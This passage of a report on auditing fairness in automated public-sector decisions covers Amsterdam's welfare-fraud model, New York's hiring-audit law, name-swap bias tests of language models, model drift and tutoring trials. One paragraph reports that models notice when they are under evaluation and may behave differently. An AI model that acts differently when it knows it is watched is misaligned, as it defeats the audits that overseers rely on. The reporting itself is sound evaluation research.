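An impact ratio also cannot show that a group is entirely missing from the data. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 percent of Barcelona's labour force, but the data include none of them. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Galdón-Clavell found the gap only by comparing the candidates with an outside labour force survey.

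An audit's result can also depend on its date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to 9 percent. With equal numbers of men and women, these figures imply an impact ratio of roughly 0.69 in 2017 and 0.87 in 2022, so an auditor using the four-fifths benchmark would have failed the service in 2017 and passed it in 2022. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69, the fall in the overall rate would still have narrowed the gap to about 3.3 points. That accounts for more than half of the narrowing, but women's relative chances also improved, and nobody documented a change that would explain this improvement.

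An agency that finds a gap may be unable to change a vendor's model, but it can usually adjust the model's scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways to do this on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. They used a research model, rather than a vendor's tool, to predict which students would drop out. The adjustments moved errors from some groups to others without consistently reducing them. Two methods favoured groups that were already better off, because they used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged.

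### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, a model the city built itself so that it could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases.

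The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so any bias in how investigators had judged those cases could carry over to the model.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. A wrong flag here means the model selected an application that, according to city staff, did not merit investigation.

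| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The city chose the third measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

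That choice made the gap look smaller than it does on the false positive rate, shown in the last row. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, but 1.7 times as likely on the false positive rate. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch. The city's measure divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, including those who merited investigation, so it understates the risk to a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong.

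The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before introducing a tool. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the original model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to applicants of non-Western nationality who had merited investigation and more weight to those who had not, and did the reverse for applicants of Western nationality. The model then associated less risk with characteristics common among non-Western applicants, though nationality was not one of its inputs.

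In tests on past applications, the correction almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure. But the difference in how often flags were wrong grew, as the identity behind Chouldechova's theorem would suggest. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

In internal tests, the corrected model seemed better than caseworkers at picking out applications that merited investigation, with a 20 percent improvement in accuracy. The city then ran it on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The bias reversed in this pilot, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

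Some of this could be chance. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of men and 12.2 percent of women. The difference would be 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6. If wrong flags were twice as common in both groups, the difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant. The city concluded in a project summary on openresearch.amsterdam that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

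The accounts also disagree about whether the model beat the caseworkers. The city's summary says that it appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The journalists found that it flagged more applications than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding those that merited investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off for flagging was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags but would not necessarily have fixed the bias.

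It is unclear whether the pilot allowed a direct comparison between the model and caseworkers. The joint investigation says that a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a comparison impossible. *Researchworthiness*, the tool's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, says that an employee checked each flagged application before any investigation began. The joint investigation may be referring to this check, but someone who knows that the model has flagged an application is not judging it independently. The city could have kept a proper comparison by sending a random half of applications to caseworkers.

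In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. In 2022, an advisory council that included welfare recipients had called for an end to the project, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's data in this way. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had also warned that the city could balance the model for migrants as a whole and still treat migrant women unfairly.

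Stopping the pilot was reasonable if the model was flagging more people for investigation without selecting them more accurately. The demand for certainty is harder to defend, because caseworkers did not meet that standard either. The city returned to a process that it had found, in its own tests, was biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model had wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

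### New York's audit law

New York City prescribes a measure of fairness for hiring tools, whereas Amsterdam chose its own. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates for jobs or promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish these ratios, the selection rates, the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

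Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several of equal weight does not need an audit.

When a tool scores applicants but leaves the employer to set a cut-off, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

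The New York audit rule counts people who "move forward in the hiring process", which could include reaching a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell is therefore not quite right to argue that an audit under the rule would have looked only at Barcelona Activa's overall hiring figures and so cleared it. But an auditor could easily have missed the largest gaps, because the rule does not require separate figures by age, salary or type of contract.

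The rule sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require a comparison with recruiters working without the tool. A ratio of 0.75 would be an improvement if recruiters alone had produced 0.60, while a ratio of 0.85 would be a decline if they had produced 0.95. Employers must tell candidates how to request another selection process if one is available, but the rule does not require employers to offer one.

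Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, which found that only 5 percent of 391 employers had posted an audit report. Of the posted audits, 96 percent reported ratios above 0.80. That figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer with a poor result has good reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law does not cover it. A missing report therefore does not prove that an employer broke the law.

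New York City has done little to check whether employers comply with its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the right agency. The city agency has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

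New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The study could provide evidence that impact ratios cannot, if the researchers find a comparison group of workers.

### Rules in the European Union and the rest of the United States

The EU AI Act classes AI systems used in employment as high-risk and requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring after a system goes into use. According to Galdón-Clavell, amendments agreed in May 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027. EU law recognises indirect discrimination but has no numerical benchmark like the four-fifths rule.

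The Act makes the provider of a system responsible for the monitoring plan, but the customer often holds the data needed to carry it out. In Barcelona, the city agency has records of who reached a shortlist, while the vendor knows how the ranking works. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies require access to a vendor's documentation and test results before they buy. Continuous monitoring would also help with tools that change between audits, since a tool built on a language model may change a lot in a year.

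United States federal employment law allows workers to challenge a practice that has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even unintentionally. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order did not repeal the statutes, and workers can still bring their own cases. In one such case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of workers to pursue age discrimination claims over software that screens applicants. New York's audits do not cover age, so they would be of little use to these workers.

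The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it. Illinois thus bans a harmful result, while New York mainly requires employers to measure and disclose. Colorado and California also have rules on automated decisions.

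A worker who challenges a rejection needs evidence about that decision, which a group's impact ratio cannot provide. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes rerunning each application with protected characteristics and close substitutes for them set to the values of the advantaged group. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it for review. In a test on census data, reviewing the 5 percent of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55 percent of the people who would have had a better result with the changed values. Because the method itself defines who counts as harmed, the test shows that it can direct reviewers efficiently, but not that the flagged decisions were wrong. The method also misses any substitute for race, sex or age that the auditor did not change.

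## Tests that change a person's name in a language model's prompt

An auditor without selection records can test a decision tool if the tool is a language model. In a paired-prompt test, the auditor gives the model the same case twice and changes only a sign of group membership, such as a name. If the answers differ consistently, the model is responding to that sign. The auditor writes both versions, so there are no differences between real applicants to adjust for.

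### From job applications to prompts

The test is adapted from field experiments on employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs, randomly assigning each a name typical of white or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. An auditor can put the same question to a language model thousands of times, with no memory carried over between calls, whereas an employer would get suspicious after reading a few such CVs.

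The auditor keeps the case and the wording of the prompt the same and changes only the name, using several names for each group because a single name can also suggest an age, a social class or a famous person. The auditor then runs each prompt many times, since language models usually generate their answers with some randomness. Suppose a model recommends an interview 70 percent of the time, whatever the name. If the auditor asks once about Emily and once about Lakisha, the two answers will differ 42 percent of the time even though there is no bias. With 1,000 answers for each name, chance alone will rarely make the two recommendation rates differ by more than 4 percentage points.

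Auditors usually compare several groups at once, so they also need to correct for the number of comparisons. Nine independent tests at the usual 5 percent level have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Collecting more answers per name does not reduce that chance or make up for testing too few names. Ten thousand answers about three Kurdish names give a precise result for those names but much less information about Kurdish names in general.

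### Hiring decisions and care records

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to applications for teaching jobs in a large US school district. They changed the materials to suggest a different race or gender and asked several language models to rate the candidates. The models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, the reverse of what Bertrand and Mullainathan had found among employers. Gaebler and colleagues suspected that this was caused by the later stages of training, in which companies try to correct biases.

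Those models are now old, and later work suggests that the details of the prompt strongly affect the results. Earlier studies had found that an instruction not to discriminate could remove bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models also responded to indirect clues, such as the candidate's college, and their written reasoning showed no sign of this.

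An auditor who tests a prompt without the agency's real instructions may therefore pass a tool that would fail with them. Deleting names does not reliably fix the problem. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percent by editing the model's internal representations of race and gender, but an agency that rents a model over the internet cannot do this.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes two more studies that make it harder to choose a test. Tanlamai and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to ignore discrimination-related content can widen a racial gap. Botelho and Wang (2026) had OpenAI's models evaluate identical startup pitches under different founders' names. The models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but did not make them more likely to win, so an auditor who counted last places would reach a different conclusion from one who counted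 winners.

The test closest to the work of a public agency examined summaries rather than decisions. Social workers in England have begun to use language models to condense long case notes. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) swapped the person's gender in the records of 617 older people from a London local authority and had several models summarise both versions. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences by gender. Google's Gemma emphasised health problems more and used more direct language in summaries about men, and it more often played down women's needs. In one pair, the summary described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, while the summary for a woman with the same record described her as independent despite her limitations.

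Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary like this could lead to a woman receiving fewer services, and a caseworker who never saw the man's version would have no reason to suspect a problem. No caseworker used the summaries in the study, so it does not show whether anyone would have received less care. Its results also show that a good result for one model cannot be assumed to hold for another, even one released in the same year.

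### How long a result lasts

Each of these results describes a model as it was on the day of the test. Agencies often rent language models from companies that can change or withdraw them, and Facchini studied what happens to an audit when a company does so.

In an invented venture capital fund, a model reads a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decides whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university vary. There are 36 names from six groups (white American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma). Three universities represent elite education (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three represent non-elite education (the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). In each run, a model evaluates all 216 resulting profiles 25 times. Facchini carried out 46 runs, a total of 248,400 calls,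 in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs that used the original pitch, a language-learning app. In October 2026, Facchini tried six models on six different pitches and found a clear premium in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. A fund might have good reasons to prefer Harvard over Utah, so the preference is not necessarily unfair. It is useful here because it is large and common to all the models, which makes changes easier to detect. Women also received more than men in all 16 runs, though the size of the gap varied widely.

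An auditor who tested the four models in September 2025 could not have repeated most of the work a year later. Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the platform Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service that Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, which refers to a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed. The prompts were identical in both years.

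The table shows some of the effects for GPT-4.1. Each figure is the difference between two average investments, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university vs other | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman vs man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
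| French name vs white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name vs white American name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university vs US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university vs US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The premium for French names seems to have vanished within a year, and the penalties for Chinese and British universities shrank. A joint test of all nine effects found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). But no single change is statistically significant once the analysis corrects for nine comparisons and treats each name, rather than each call, as a separate observation. The French result, for example, has a p-value below 0.001 if every call counts separately, but 0.131 by the stricter method, because it depends on only six French and six American names.

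So the model's biases probably changed, but it is unclear which ones. Even the joint result calls for some caution, because it does not appear to use the bootstrap method that Facchini applied to the individual effects, and conventional tests with only 36 names tend to find differences too easily. However, the October figures are close to those from five weeks earlier, which suggests that the larger shift over the year was more than ordinary variation between runs.

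Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what caused the shift. Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which a provider keeps the model but changes its safety filters, default settings or hardware, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model. The 2025 records do not include the system's report of which model answered, so either could be the cause.

Replacing a model can also shift a bias from one outcome to another that the old audit didn't measure. Under DeepSeek's 2025 model, founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely to get funding, and those who got it received about €30,400 more than other funded founders. Under its 2026 successor, they were 33 points more likely to get funding but received about €9,400 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two-thirds.

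Standardised measures can also mislead. Mistral's premium rose from 0.23 to 0.51 on the scale used in the table, although the gap in euros fell from about €24,100 to €19,700. The new model's investments varied much less, so the smaller gap was larger relative to their spread.

Some changes came within weeks. The premium in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October 2026, although the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once and cannot say whether the rise was a real change or noise. On 8 October 2026, 24 days after Facchini had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google announced that requests for that model now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The measured premium was 0.41 for the old model and 0.61 for the new one.

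### Notice of changes

Facchini also read the policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI to see how much notice customers get before a provider withdraws a model.

| Company | Notice promised for standard models | Notice given in the study's cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet to compare |
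| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In the two cases where we can compare the promised notice with the actual notice, the company gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter periods for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for this one. The companies make these promises in documentation that they can edit at any time. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and all of them let the company change or discontinue the service.

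These notice periods cover withdrawals, but smaller changes may come without warning. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output. Anthropic promises not to change its fixed versions, but the promise excludes safety filters, default settings and infrastructure. In July 2026 it redeployed one model, Fable 5, with a new safety filter and the same underlying weights. Companies announce such changes on their websites, if anywhere, and not in the model's responses, so an agency can keep relying on an audit of a model it no longer uses. Under New York City's hiring law, for example, an audit is valid for a year, longer than any of the notice periods.

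Facchini recommends testing several generations of models instead of one, arguing that the whole class of models shares the bias and only the evidence goes out of date. That works for the elite-university premium, which appeared nearly everywhere, but not for the premium for French names, which disappeared from a single model within a year. For most questions about ethnicity, an agency would be safer following the other recommendations, which are to record which version produced each response and to repeat the test whenever the provider announces a change or the reported version changes. The agency also needs regular checks to catch unannounced changes. An agency that runs an openly available model on its own computers avoids most of the problem, because it decides when the model changes.

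The study has other limits. ChatGPT generated the names, and nobody checked how people perceive them. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the data from the first two rounds, and the results come from a single invented task. These limits cast little doubt on the simplest finding, that three of the four models were no longer available to re-test after a year.

### Replaying real chats

Invented hiring and investment decisions resemble only a small part of what people do with chatbots. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) point out in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that people use ChatGPT more often to write their own CV than to screen other people's. They call fairness towards the chatbot's user "first-person fairness" and fairness towards someone an institution is judging "third-person fairness".

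To measure it, researchers at OpenAI replayed the opening messages of real chats and changed the user's name stored in the system. ChatGPT can store details such as this name from earlier conversations, and at the time of the study it had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats.

One opening message asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95 percent of the time when the user's name was Anthony, but its answers were split almost evenly between the two fields when the name was Ashley. Because either answer is reasonable, a single user would notice nothing odd.

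Counting the stereotyped pairs of answers is not enough to measure this bias. If the chatbot gave both users each kind of answer half the time, then in 25 percent of pairs Ashley would get education and Anthony engineering, purely by chance. In another 25 percent it would be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the second rate from the first:

harmful-stereotype score = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

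With equal treatment, the score is 25 − 25 = 0. If Ashley instead gets education projects 50 percent of the time and Anthony 5 percent, the stereotyped pair occurs in 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5 percent of cases and the reversed pair in 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5 percent. The score is then 45 percentage points, which equals the difference between the two rates of education answers. The overall score is the average over many messages, so a stereotype in one could cancel out a reversed stereotype in another, but Eloundou and colleagues rarely found reversed ones.

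People could not read millions of private chats, so the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o, rate the pairs. At first they told it which answer had gone to which group, and it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often contradicted itself by doing the same when they swapped the groups. They solved this by hiding the groups and asking the model whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to whom. The model rated every pair twice, in both orders, in case it favoured whichever answer came first.

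OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that about 0.1 percent of cases showed a harmful stereotype. The rate reached about 1 percent in some areas for older models and was highest for requests to write a story. The quality and accuracy of the answers did not differ by the user's apparent race or gender. Eloundou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning late in training greatly reduced the bias.

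A rate of 0.1 percent in the 15 percent of chats where ChatGPT knew the user's name is roughly 150 chats in every million. This is a small problem for any one user, particularly if the result is a story with a stereotyped hero, but it adds up across so many users.

The figures for race are less trustworthy than those for gender. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90 percent of the time on gender stereotypes, but less often on racial and ethnic ones. It also found fewer racial stereotypes, either because there were fewer or because it may have missed more of them. People also disagree about what counts as a harmful stereotype, so some ratings could be disputed even if GPT-4o matched the average rater perfectly.

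The study's coverage is also limited. The researchers sorted messages into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter, but these accounted for only about a third of all messages. The rest were too varied to classify this way and could include unusual requests where bias does more damage. The study also used only the first message of each chat, mainly in English, and names common in the United States. Outsiders cannot reproduce the results because the chats are private, but they can apply the same method to other chats.

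An average over all requests also gives a bedtime story the same weight as a question about medication. *HALF* (2025), a proposed set of fairness tests, weights biases from 1 to 3 by how much harm they would do. It gives general-purpose chatbots the lowest weight, on the grounds that their users can usually look elsewhere for information. This rule is doubtful for public agencies, because a caseworker can use the same chatbot for minor tasks and for serious ones, such as summarising a family's history of abuse.

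### OpenAI's later results

OpenAI said in 2024 that the method had become part of its standard tests and would inform its decisions about releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a shorter version of the test. The user gives a name, gets a greeting, and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o again rates the differences. The card covers names associated with men or women but not names associated with racial groups, and it shows the results in a chart without discussing them.

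The test consists of over 600 requests that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI says they are about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides each model's score by ten to estimate its bias in practice. The factor of ten may not be right for a new model. If an old and a new model were equally biased overall but on different requests, a test built from the old model's worst cases would make the new one look better. The comparison is therefore more useful for checking whether known problems have gone than for finding new ones.

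OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has no main section on bias. OpenAI may well still run the test, but an agency that moves from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra should not assume that the earlier result applies to the new model. OpenAI notes in both cards that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch, which fits what Facchini found.

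The two cards also give a reason to prefer replayed chats to invented cases. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in normal use. OpenAI found that remarks about being graded or monitored were very rare in GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning in simulations based on real conversations, but much more common in some purpose-built tests. OpenAI also reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found mentions of being under evaluation in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 41 to 51 percent of samples from Apollo's tests, depending on reasoning effort. None of these tests was about fairness, so they do not show that models hide bias. But a model can easily recognise a test when one prompt contains identical CVs from Emily and Lakisha, so auditors should at least put each version in a separate call.

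### Accents

Voice systems pick up signs of group membership from speech, even when nobody types them in. An auditor can measure these systems' accuracy directly by comparing their output with a correct transcript. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. On average, the systems got about 35 words in every 100 wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large for identical phrases, so it came from how the systems processed the sound of the speech, not from word choice.

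Those systems are several generations old, and error rates have presumably fallen since. Newer models can also respond to speech without first transcribing it, so audits need to compare the quality of their answers across speakers. OpenAI cites its tests of GPT-4o's voice mode as an example of first-person fairness for speech. In those tests, the model did slightly worse on four standard tasks with a varied set of human voices than with OpenAI's synthetic voice, but the difference was not statistically significant. An average over many speakers can still hide a poor result for one accent, particularly if only a few people in the test have it.

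If a child protection hotline used software to transcribe its calls, and the software made more errors for callers with certain accents, staff would have less information about those calls when deciding whether to visit. A paired test on typed names would not detect this problem.

### What identical treatment leaves out

A paired-prompt test isolates the effect of a signal of group membership better than almost any study of real decisions, because only that signal changes. But a tool can treat identical records identically and still be unfair. The hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues examined did not use race, so a paired test would have found no difference, but the tool still passed over sicker Black patients. A language model that reads an agency's files can make the same mistake if the files understate one group's needs or exaggerate its risks.

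First-person tests, which change the user's name, are further removed from most agency decisions. When a caseworker asks a chatbot about a family, the caseworker is the user. The test then shows whether a caseworker named Ashley gets different advice from one named Anthony, but the audit should look for harm to the family. The test fits better when members of the public ask the chatbot for help themselves, for example with a benefits claim.

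None of these studies compares the model with the staff who would otherwise do the work, so they cannot show whether its gaps are larger or smaller than the staff's. An agency could test this by giving its staff the same paired cases, with each person seeing only one version of each. Facchini cites a roughly similar experiment on human investors, in which Gornall and Strebulaev (2025) varied only the founder's name and found slightly more interest in women and Asian founders. Language models that favour women may therefore be doing what investors already do, although the two experiments used different pitches and measured different things.

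Even a good comparison of this sort would cover only the human-only and tool-only systems. Staff who read a slanted summary might correct it using what they know about the person, or they might accept it, and researchers can't tell which from the model's output alone. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers still know little about how decisions in a model's development affect fairness when people use it. It recommends that organisations which deploy a model test it themselves, since they are closer to its users.

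An agency would run such a test on its own prompts and a sample of its own records, swapping names and other clues to identity, before adopting a model and after every change of model. If a new version's summaries start to play down women's needs, the agency can go back to the old version, if it is still available, before any caseworker relies on them. Even if the test finds no differences, only a trial that follows what happens to people can show whether anyone received better care.

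## Trials of who gains from a general-purpose assistant

A few randomised trials of assistants built on language models now report results by group. Most come from education, where the person using the assistant is usually also the one meant to benefit. In child protection hotlines, by contrast, staff see the score and families bear the consequences. The assistant trials are still the closest match to the trials in Colorado and Dane County, because they compare outcomes for people with and without access.

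### Access, use and benefit

A group may gain less than others because fewer of its members have the assistant, because fewer of those who have it use it, or because those who use it get less out of it. Roughly:

average gain = share with access × share of those who use it × gain per user

Suppose 80 percent of richer students have access to a chatbot and half of those use it, while 40 percent of poorer students have access and a quarter of those use it. If every user gains 0.2 standard deviations, richer students gain 0.08 on average and poorer students gain 0.02. A paired-prompt test would not detect this gap, because the chatbot helps every user equally.

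Access in a trial is assigned by lottery, so the results can't show who would have access otherwise. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites earlier research in which advantaged families were more likely to claim optional educational resources.

Gaps in use can remain even when everyone has access. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, a trial in a university marketing course, students with jobs used the tutor less than students without them. The tutor had no detectable effect on performance, so students with jobs probably lost little by using it less. Overall use can also be so low that gaps hardly matter. According to LA School Report, students averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one school district and about five in another, when schools expected two 30-minute sessions.

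Staff can try to close a gap in use by offering help before anyone asks. Gurung, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a system that combines human tutors with software. The tutors approached students with below-median test scores and left the others to ask for help.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, a lottery picked about half of the maths classes. For eight weeks, teachers in those classes were to spend two of their four weekly maths lessons on Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly replies with questions. Students worked in pairs on a shared device. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini.

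Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for students who started one standard deviation above average, but only 0.06 for those who started one below. Weaker students therefore finished further behind stronger ones than they would have in ordinary lessons. For students who started one standard deviation apart, the estimated gap at the end was 0.19 in ordinary classes and 0.38 in Gemini classes.

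Scores rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in grade 8 but fell by 0.08 in grade 7. Both grades took the same tests, and the grade 8 students probably started with higher scores. Strong students may therefore appear to have gained more partly because more of them were in grade 8, or grade 8 may appear to have gained more partly because its students were stronger. Google and Fab AI estimated the effects by grade and by starting score separately, so it is hard to tell which. There were also only 16 grade 7 classes, too few to put much weight on a small loss.

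The trial could not show what weaker students did differently. Students shared tablets, and the researchers removed names from the chats, so they could not match a conversation to a test score. The schools also had more support than an ordinary rollout might provide, including a monitor at each school who charged the devices and fixed technical problems.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints rather than answers, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. A lottery picked one or two of the three grades in each school. Students in those grades who were behind in maths used Khan Academy's practice software with Khanmigo during their existing remedial sessions. Their counterparts in the other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which often included different software without an AI tutor.

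The programme raised maths scores by 0.04 standard deviations a term, or 0.06 to 0.08 over a school year. Earlier research on Khan Academy without AI found similar gains per hour of practice. Almost every student tried the tutor, but the median student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. So the practice software probably produced most of the gain.

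The table shows, in standard deviations, how the effect differed between groups in the two trials. A positive difference means the first group named gained more.

| Trial | Comparison | Average effect | Difference in effect | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Girls vs boys | 0.26 | +0.08 | 0.09 |
| Sierra Leone | Grade 8 vs grade 7 | 0.26 | +0.43 | 0.14 |
| Tennessee | Girls vs boys | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
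| Tennessee | Black students vs others | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tennessee | Hispanic students vs others | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Tennessee | Eligible for free or reduced-price meals vs others | 0.04 | +0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tennessee | Special education vs others | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The Tennessee differences are all close to zero, but Oreopoulos and Low point out that the trial can rule out only differences larger than about 0.05, and the average effect was smaller than that. The data are therefore consistent with Black students gaining as much as everyone else or gaining nothing.

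The average effect alone is evidence about disadvantaged students, because every student in the trial had needed remedial maths and about two-thirds were eligible for free or reduced-price meals. An agency that introduces an assistant where need is greatest can help disadvantaged people even if it can't measure differences among them.

### A university tutor that lowered grades

Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that an assistant can do harm. They randomised 30 instructors at a large US public university, who taught 2,379 students in autumn 2025. One of the two groups had a tutor based on GPT-4o, which answered questions using materials the instructor had chosen.

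 Instructors in the treatment group offered it on their course websites, and the others taught without it.

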